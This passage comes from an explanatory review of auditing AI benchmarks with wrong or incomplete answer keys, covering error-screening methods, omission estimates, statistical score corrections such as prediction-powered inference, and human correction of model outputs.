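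Suppose 30 of the 50 weaker models match the reference, but only 5 of the 50 stronger ones do. A curve that can't fall as models get stronger fits best when it is nearly flat at 35%. Its average log-likelihood is about −0.65 per model, where values closer to zero mean a better fit. A curve that falls from about 60% for the weaker models to 10% for the stronger ones has an average of about −0.50. The falling curve fits better by 0.15, which would put the question on the list for review.

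The method flagged a question about how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The reference answer is 150, but the correct answer is 240, which isn't among the options.

Land and Bikel ranked the questions by this difference and compared the result with simpler rankings:

| How the questions were ranked | Share of the top 200 with a wrong reference |
|---|---|
| Difference between the two curves | 95.0% |
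| Disagreement with the key among the ten strongest models | 91.5% |
| A classifier trained on a, b, c and d | 90.0% |
| Disagreement with the key among all models | 73.5% |

These figures leave out questions on which the best answer is a matter of taste. Counting how often the ten strongest models reject a reference scores only 3.5 points below the new method, or 7 questions in 200, so an auditor could get most of the benefit from that count alone. The new method also needs many models. Its precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models but 71% with 7, slightly below the 75% from simple disagreement.

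GPT-5.4 decided which references were wrong, because there were too many for people to check. The 95% therefore measures agreement with another strong model, which may make the same mistakes as the models that produced the ranking. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out mistakes that many models share. Land and Bikel also reviewed the highest-ranked questions by hand, except those in GPQA Diamond, which experts wrote. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many faults accurately but sometimes defended a reference when either answer was acceptable.

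The method flagged 874 questions. GPT-5.4 labelled the reference wrong or debatable in 81% of these, or about 710, and in 3% of the unflagged questions. Because there were far more unflagged questions, that 3% amounts to roughly 550, so the method missed around four in ten of the wrong or debatable references.

It also can't rank questions on which all the models agree, so Land and Bikel set those aside. On 27 of them, every generative model rejected the reference. Land and Bikel inspected these by hand and judged 22 references wrong and the other 5 a matter of taste. Auditors should therefore check such questions separately. If every model matches a wrong reference, though, their answers won't reveal the error.

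The method also raised false alarms on 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, whose answers other experts had confirmed. On these six, weaker models seemed to guess while stronger ones chose the same tempting wrong option, which produces the same pattern as a wrong reference. Experts can therefore use the ranking to decide which questions to check first, but the ranking alone isn't enough to correct the answer key.

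### Estimating what a reference leaves out

These screening methods need a right or wrong mark for each question, so they can't measure how many facts are missing from a caption or summary. An auditor can estimate that number by asking a second person to list the facts in the raw input without seeing the reference, then counting how many of those facts also appear in the reference.

Biologists use the same method to count fish. In an example from *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a biologist catches 7 fish, marks them and lets them go. In a later catch, 40% of the fish are marked. The first 7 were therefore probably about 40% of all the fish, which puts the total at about 17. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), the method goes back to a study of migrating fish in 1896. Software engineers also use it to estimate how many bugs their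 inspectors have missed.

Suppose the reference has 40 facts, the second list has 30, and 24 are on both. The reference contains 24 of the second person's 30 facts, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all the facts, the total is

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

About 10 facts are missing from the reference. The two lists contain 46 different facts between them, so about 4 are on neither list.

This formula is slightly biased for short lists, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes. A common correction, Chapman's formula, adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. Here it gives 49.8, so it makes little difference.

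A bigger problem is that the formula assumes every fact is equally likely to be noticed. Suppose there are 70 facts, and 20 are so obvious that both people list them. Of the other 50, the first person notices 20 and the second notices 10. If they notice these independently, about 4 will be on both lists (50 × 0.4 × 0.2). The lists again have 40 and 30 facts, with 24 in common, so the formula still gives 50. But the reference covers only 57% of the facts, not 80%.

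Shared instructions have the same effect. Two caption writers told to skip unimportant details will leave out many of the same things. Two language models that draft the reference for a meeting summary may do the same. An auditor should therefore ask the second person to list everything, including small background details.

False entries instead make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that if the first list is complete and correct, false entries in the second multiply the estimated total by the inverse of that list's precision. In this example, if 5 of the second person's 30 facts are false and match nothing in the reference, removing them lowers the estimate from 50 to 40 × 25 / 24, or about 42. Missing a match, such as failing to see that "a mug" and "a cup" are the same object, also makes the estimate too high.

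These methods have a mixed record. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* reports that a group of related estimators reached the true number of missing entries for 5 of 8 Wikidata categories.

A more reliable but slower option is to label a small part of the data completely. *ABCD-LINK* (2025), on finding links between passages in different documents, had the same problem as DocRED, because annotators checked only the links that a program had suggested. The researchers had every link labelled in about 10% of two of their datasets, which gave 102 links in one and 80 in the other. This let them measure how many real links the program had missed.

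### How audits can mislead

Many audits review only the answers that were marked wrong. This can uncover correct answers that were penalized, but not wrong answers that were given credit. Suppose a model is marked correct on 900 of 1,000 questions. Experts review the other 100 answers and find that 40 were correct, so the model's score rises from 90% to 94%. But if 20 of the original 900 were wrong answers that matched wrong references, its true accuracy is 92%. The experts would discover this only if they also checked some of the answers marked correct.

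Most of the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues had this limitation, but the MedCalc-Bench audit didn't. Wrong references are also more common among failures, as in ImageNet-Hard, so checking only failures would overstate a benchmark's overall error rate.

Once auditors have found wrong references, they can check which models match them unusually often. Land and Bikel did this for reward models, which score other models' responses. On tests of which response people prefer, one reward model matched 78% of the flagged references, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have been trained on some of the benchmark's labels, but the researchers couldn't check its training data.

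Using models as auditors saves expert time, but several models may miss the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases in which an automatic judge had confidently contradicted the benchmark's label. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Some of those labels may be wrong, but three judges that agree this often don't provide three independent checks. Guo found a similar problem with ImageNet-A, where two leading models missed almost all the wrong labels that a human volunteer had found.

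Experts disagree too, though how often depends on the task. For *PhoneValue-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on inspecting used smartphones, two people independently labelled about 10% of the orders. Only about 7.4% of the items they both labelled needed a senior reviewer, mainly because of borderline damage or missing photographs of the phone's sides. More abstract judgements are harder to agree on. In *KLEAR*, two annotators rated how much reasoning each of 60 questions required beyond recalling facts, and their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.60).

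Sometimes an expert can't choose a single correct answer because the question has two reasonable ones. In another question that Land and Bikel reviewed, a man hires a carriage for four hours and gets one hour free. The first paid hour costs $15, and each hour after that is "twice the cost". If the price doubles every hour, he pays $105. If both later hours cost twice as much as the first, he pays $75, which is the reference answer. Changing the reference to $105 would only shift the false penalty to models that answer $75, so the auditor should accept both answers or remove the question.

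## How can a score be corrected when the answer key is imperfect?

Experts can estimate how many references are wrong without checking all of them. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and earlier screening marks 300 of them as disputed. Experts check a random 100 of the disputed items and a random 100 of the rest. They find wrong references on 60% of the disputed items and 2% of the others. The estimated error rate for the whole key is

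0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 19.4%

Pooling the two samples would give 62 wrong references out of 200, or 31%. That is too high, because disputed items make up half of the checked items but only 30% of the benchmark. Sampling disputed and undisputed items separately also lets the experts check fewer items for the same precision. With 200 items, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, compared with 5.5 if the experts had picked them at random from the whole benchmark.

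With this error rate, a model that scores 65% could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 46% to 84%, assuming the grader makes no mistakes. To get a better estimate, experts also have to mark some of the model's answers against the raw input.

### Correcting for false penalties and false credit

The experts' marks give two rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the benchmark scores as correct, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it scores as wrong. Both describe the whole scoring process, so they cover wrong references, rejected paraphrases and a judge's mistakes. If A is the model's true accuracy, its expected score S is

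S = A × sensitivity + (1 − A) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives the correction:

A = (S + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a score of 0.65, a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.97, the corrected score is 0.62 / 0.69, or 0.90. That is above the 84% limit because the grader also rejected some correct answers that had a correct reference.

The earlier formula for questions with one correct answer is a special case of this correction, with a sensitivity of 1 − e and a specificity of 1 − em. Two researchers first published the correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges.

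An imperfect grader can make a score too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. This judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%. In the example with a sensitivity of 0.72, the turning point is about 10%, so the benchmark understates the accuracy of almost every model.

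*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of points from different reviewers of scientific papers, which GPT-5.4 labelled as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. At those rates, if it labelled 10% of a large set of pairs as similar, the corrected figure would be about 8%. The paper notes that the correction assumes the same two rates for all 65,704 pairs.

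### Why each model needs its own rates

That assumption is risky when a benchmark compares models, especially if its references leave things out. In the earlier example, a strict grader credited 60% of the detailed model's true statements and 95% of the terse model's, which are the grader's sensitivities for the two models. Dividing each model's observed precision by its own sensitivity recovers the true precisions, 0.95 and 0.90. Dividing both by the average sensitivity, 0.775, gives 0.74 for the detailed model and an impossible 1.10 for the terse one.

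Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem with real judges. They read a model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions, without its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a sensitivity of 0.988 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.746 for Gemma 3 12B. These are the results for the two models:

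| Estimate | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | 5 points |
| Judge's uncorrected score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −13 points |
| Corrected with Qwen's rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33 points |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | 0 points |

The uncorrected scores put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with the shared rates made the error much worse. Using each model's own rates removed the false lead, but the 95% confidence interval was −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

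The interval is so wide because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that only guesses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a judge does better than guessing. For Gemma's biology answers, J was about 0.09, so dividing by it made any error in the numerator roughly eleven times larger.

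Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models. A small difference doesn't prove that shared rates are safe. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the measured difference in J could have been due to chance, but the correction with shared rates still put Gemma 9 points behind.

### Combining expert marks with cheap scores

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses a few expert marks to correct a large number of imperfect scores. Its simplest form takes the average imperfect score on the answers experts didn't mark. It then adds the average difference on the answers they did mark, calculated as the expert mark minus the imperfect score.

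Suppose the model in the first example has 1,000 answers, and experts mark a random sample of 200. They accept 178, or 89%, but under the benchmark's scoring only 129 of the same 200, or 64.5%, are correct. The benchmark's score is 24.5 points too low on the checked answers. If the model scores 65% on the other 800, its estimated true accuracy is 65 + 24.5 = 89.5%.

According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a review of the method, the corrected result stays valid even if the uncorrected scores are poor, though poor scores add little precision. But whatever produces the uncorrected scores must not have learned from the expert marks used in the correction.

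*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the cheap scores:

estimate = expert average + λ × (cheap average on unchecked answers − cheap average on checked answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the expert marks. The software chooses λ from the data, and *PPI++* reports that choosing it this way is essentially never worse than either extreme.

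The next table shows the results of four methods applied to the same 200 expert marks. We assume that 128 of the 129 answers the benchmark accepted were correct. The margins are approximate and are calculated by treating the 1,000 questions as a sample of all similar questions.

| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 90% | ±10 points |
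| Original prediction-powered inference | 90% | ±7 points |
| *PPI++* | 89% | ±4.0 points |
| Expert marks alone | 89% | ±4.3 points |

Here the scores from the imperfect key are almost worthless, and they add so much noise that the first two methods do worse than using the expert marks alone. The scores help more when they usually agree with the experts. Suppose a model is 70% accurate, its test has more than 10,000 answers, and the scores from the imperfect key match the experts on 95% of them, with errors in both directions. Then 200 expert marks alone give a margin of error of about 6 points, and the original method reduces it to about 3.

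Lee and colleagues worked out when the sensitivity and specificity correction is more precise than human marks alone. Even with unlimited machine-scored answers, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% on both. If both are 90%, the correction is more precise only for models with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%. The best models are often above that range, so the correction may help little on a benchmark they have nearly saturated.

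The researchers tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous replies, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark. The correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide when a tenth of the human votes were used as the checked sample.

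Lee and colleagues still prefer this correction to prediction-powered inference because it can work even when the checked answers aren't typical of the test. For example, a set collected to study a judge's mistakes might contain far more wrong answers than usual. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the correction is still unbiased, but prediction-powered inference isn't.

Fiedler's results show that that condition can fail badly between models. With marks for each model's own answers, *PPI++* put Gemma ahead in biology, but by 14 points instead of 5, and its estimate for maths was within a point of the true gap. When a benchmark's references are lossy, sensitivity depends on which details a model mentions, so the safest choice is to mark a random sample of each model's answers on the test itself.

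If experts deliberately check a larger share of the disputed items, they have to weight the sample as in the error-rate calculation. They need to take further care if they use earlier results to choose which items to check next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume earlier results don't affect this choice, and it develops a version for ranking models without that assumption.

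Another option is to use automated scores only where they are likely to be right. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tests this on about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbots. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human preference only 68% of the time, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict which of its judgements would match.

### When two keys are both defensible

These corrections assume that the experts' marks are right. Sometimes two keys are both reasonable and neither is clearly correct, as in the study of personal information by Kulshreshtha and colleagues. The released key in that study favoured the first annotator by default. Switching to the expert key lowered that annotator's F1 by 4.95 points (95% confidence interval 3.23 to 6.27) and the second annotator's by 2.00 points (0.26 to 3.37).

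Much of the disagreement between the annotators came from different conventions about which words to mark. They might differ over whether a title is part of a name, or whether a country code is part of a phone number. When they marked exactly the same words, they chose the same label about 97% of the time.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues suggest publishing a "reference-sensitivity band" next to each score. To calculate it, a benchmark's builders score the same outputs against each defensible key and measure how far the overall scores move. The band, here 6.3 points, is the upper end of the confidence interval for the largest movement. The calculation needs no new annotation if the builders have kept every annotator's labels.

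The band is a rough warning that a smaller difference between two systems could depend on the choice of key. It isn't a test of statistical significance, and it can be too wide for comparing systems, since two systems whose scores both fall by 5 points keep the same gap. The change in the gap is more informative. Here, the first annotator led by 2.83 points under the released key and trailed by 0.12 under the expert key, a change of 2.95 points.

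The band can also be too narrow for part of a benchmark. In Hindi, the first annotator's score fell by 7.55 points, more than the whole band.

The 6.3 points are also partly due to the first annotator being scored against a key that copied their own work. A band based on the second annotator would be 3.4 points. The outputs were human annotations, so neither figure estimates how much a model's score would move. On the 135 texts where the released key copied neither annotator, the change in the gap almost disappeared, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

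### Checking what the reference doesn't mention

A better scoring rule can prevent some false penalties, leaving less to correct afterwards. For open-ended answers, the grader can mark each statement as supported by the reference, contradicted by it, or not mentioned in it, then check the unmentioned statements against the raw input, as in image-checked precision.

A diagnostic prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL* also has the judge check contradictions against the image. If the reference caption mentions birds but the model correctly reports kites, the judge doesn't count the kites as a hallucination. It also doesn't count statements it can't confirm or refute, so it could miss some invented details. And because the judge looks only for differences between the two captions, it would miss the error if both mentioned birds.

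Experts can use the same division to save time. The reference contained 570 of the detailed model's 1,000 statements, which leaves 430 to check. If experts check 100 of those at random and find 88 true, the estimated precision is 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.88, or about 0.95, with a margin of error of about 3 points. They should also check a few of the 570, in case the reference is wrong.

*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) applied a version of this idea to programs that turn tables into text. It introduced PARENT, a measure that compares short runs of words in a model's text with both the reference and the table. If a table gives a footballer's birth date and club but the reference biography mentions only the date, a model that also names the club loses no precision, because the club is in the table. But anything in either source effectively counts as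 correct, so a mistake copied from the reference can also raise the score.

Part of PARENT's recall score rewards facts from the table even if the reference omits them, which can encourage a model to list the whole table. *ToTTo* (2020), a dataset in which part of each table is highlighted, changes the measure so that only the highlighted part earns this reward.

Checking a detail in a photograph is much harder than looking up a word in a table. Khan and colleagues found that judges can miss errors even when they have the image, so experts need to review a sample of the image checks.

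### Why precision needs coverage beside it

A terse model can still score well even if every statement is checked against the raw input. Coverage, the share of relevant facts that the model mentions, would reveal the problem, but it is hard to measure without a complete list of those facts.

Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, made such lists from Formula 1 timing data. For 7,253 decisions in 157 races, a program worked out facts such as when a driver stopped for tyres and whether the move gained time. Models received the data and explained each decision in English, Spanish or Portuguese. Each statement they made counted as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify from the data.

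In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of six leading models (0.89) but the lowest F1 (0.61), because it mentioned only 46% of the listed facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned 84% of them and had the highest F1 (0.83), despite a lower precision of 0.82.

In the study's most extreme result, grok-4.3 had the second-highest precision and the highest F1 in English, although a content filter had removed about a third of its questions. The rankings by precision and by F1 differed in all three languages, and Santillana found the same effect with weather forecasts.

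When Santillana told five of the models to mention every fact the data supported, average coverage in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

Coverage can also reward a model for learning what is on the list. Santillana trained a model with only 1 billion parameters on explanations that followed a template containing the key facts. The model reached an F1 of 0.98, higher than any of the leading models, but Santillana cautions that it may just have learned the template. The list is complete only for the kinds of fact the program looks for, so a good explanation based on other facts would earn no coverage.

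### Having people correct the output

Evaluators can also do without a fixed reference by having people correct each output against the raw input. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), six models described 196 short videos. Annotators watched each video and either accepted the model's overview or rewrote the parts that were wrong, recording the type of each error. A model isn't penalized for including a true detail, even if nobody else would have mentioned it, because the detail needs no correction.

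The annotators accepted between 54% and 73% of the overviews, depending on the model. The researchers then tested whether BLEU-4, a common measure of shared wording, could separate accepted overviews from rejected ones. They scored each overview against other models' approved descriptions of the same video. A randomly chosen accepted overview scored higher than a rejected one only 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Using only the human corrections as references didn't help (48%).

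Measuring how much annotators rewrote adds information that a pass rate lacks. Annotators corrected 47% of the overviews from Qwen3.8-27B and 42% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. But if only corrections of at least 16 words count, Gemini has the higher rate, at 16% compared with 12% for Qwen. The length of a correction doesn't always show how serious the error was, though, since changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

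The method depends on how closely annotators check the captions. The same annotators also reviewed descriptions of short segments of each video. They recorded camera errors, such as mistaking a camera movement for a movement of the subject, in 12.8% of captions when checking segment by segment, but in only 2.7% when reading the overview. Part of the difference arises because the segment descriptions had a separate field for camera work, while an overview could leave camera work out.

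Annotators saw the model's text before correcting it, so they may have accepted plausible mistakes. We can't tell from the study how often this happened, because no two people reviewed the same caption independently. A second reviewer checked the work but could see the first annotator's decisions.

Human correction also takes a lot of labour, which must be repeated for every new model. Correcting the 1,154 captions took 21 annotators ten days. Khedia and colleagues found that a typical correction kept 93.5% of the original model's words, so reusing these corrections as references would favour models that choose the same details and wording as the original model.
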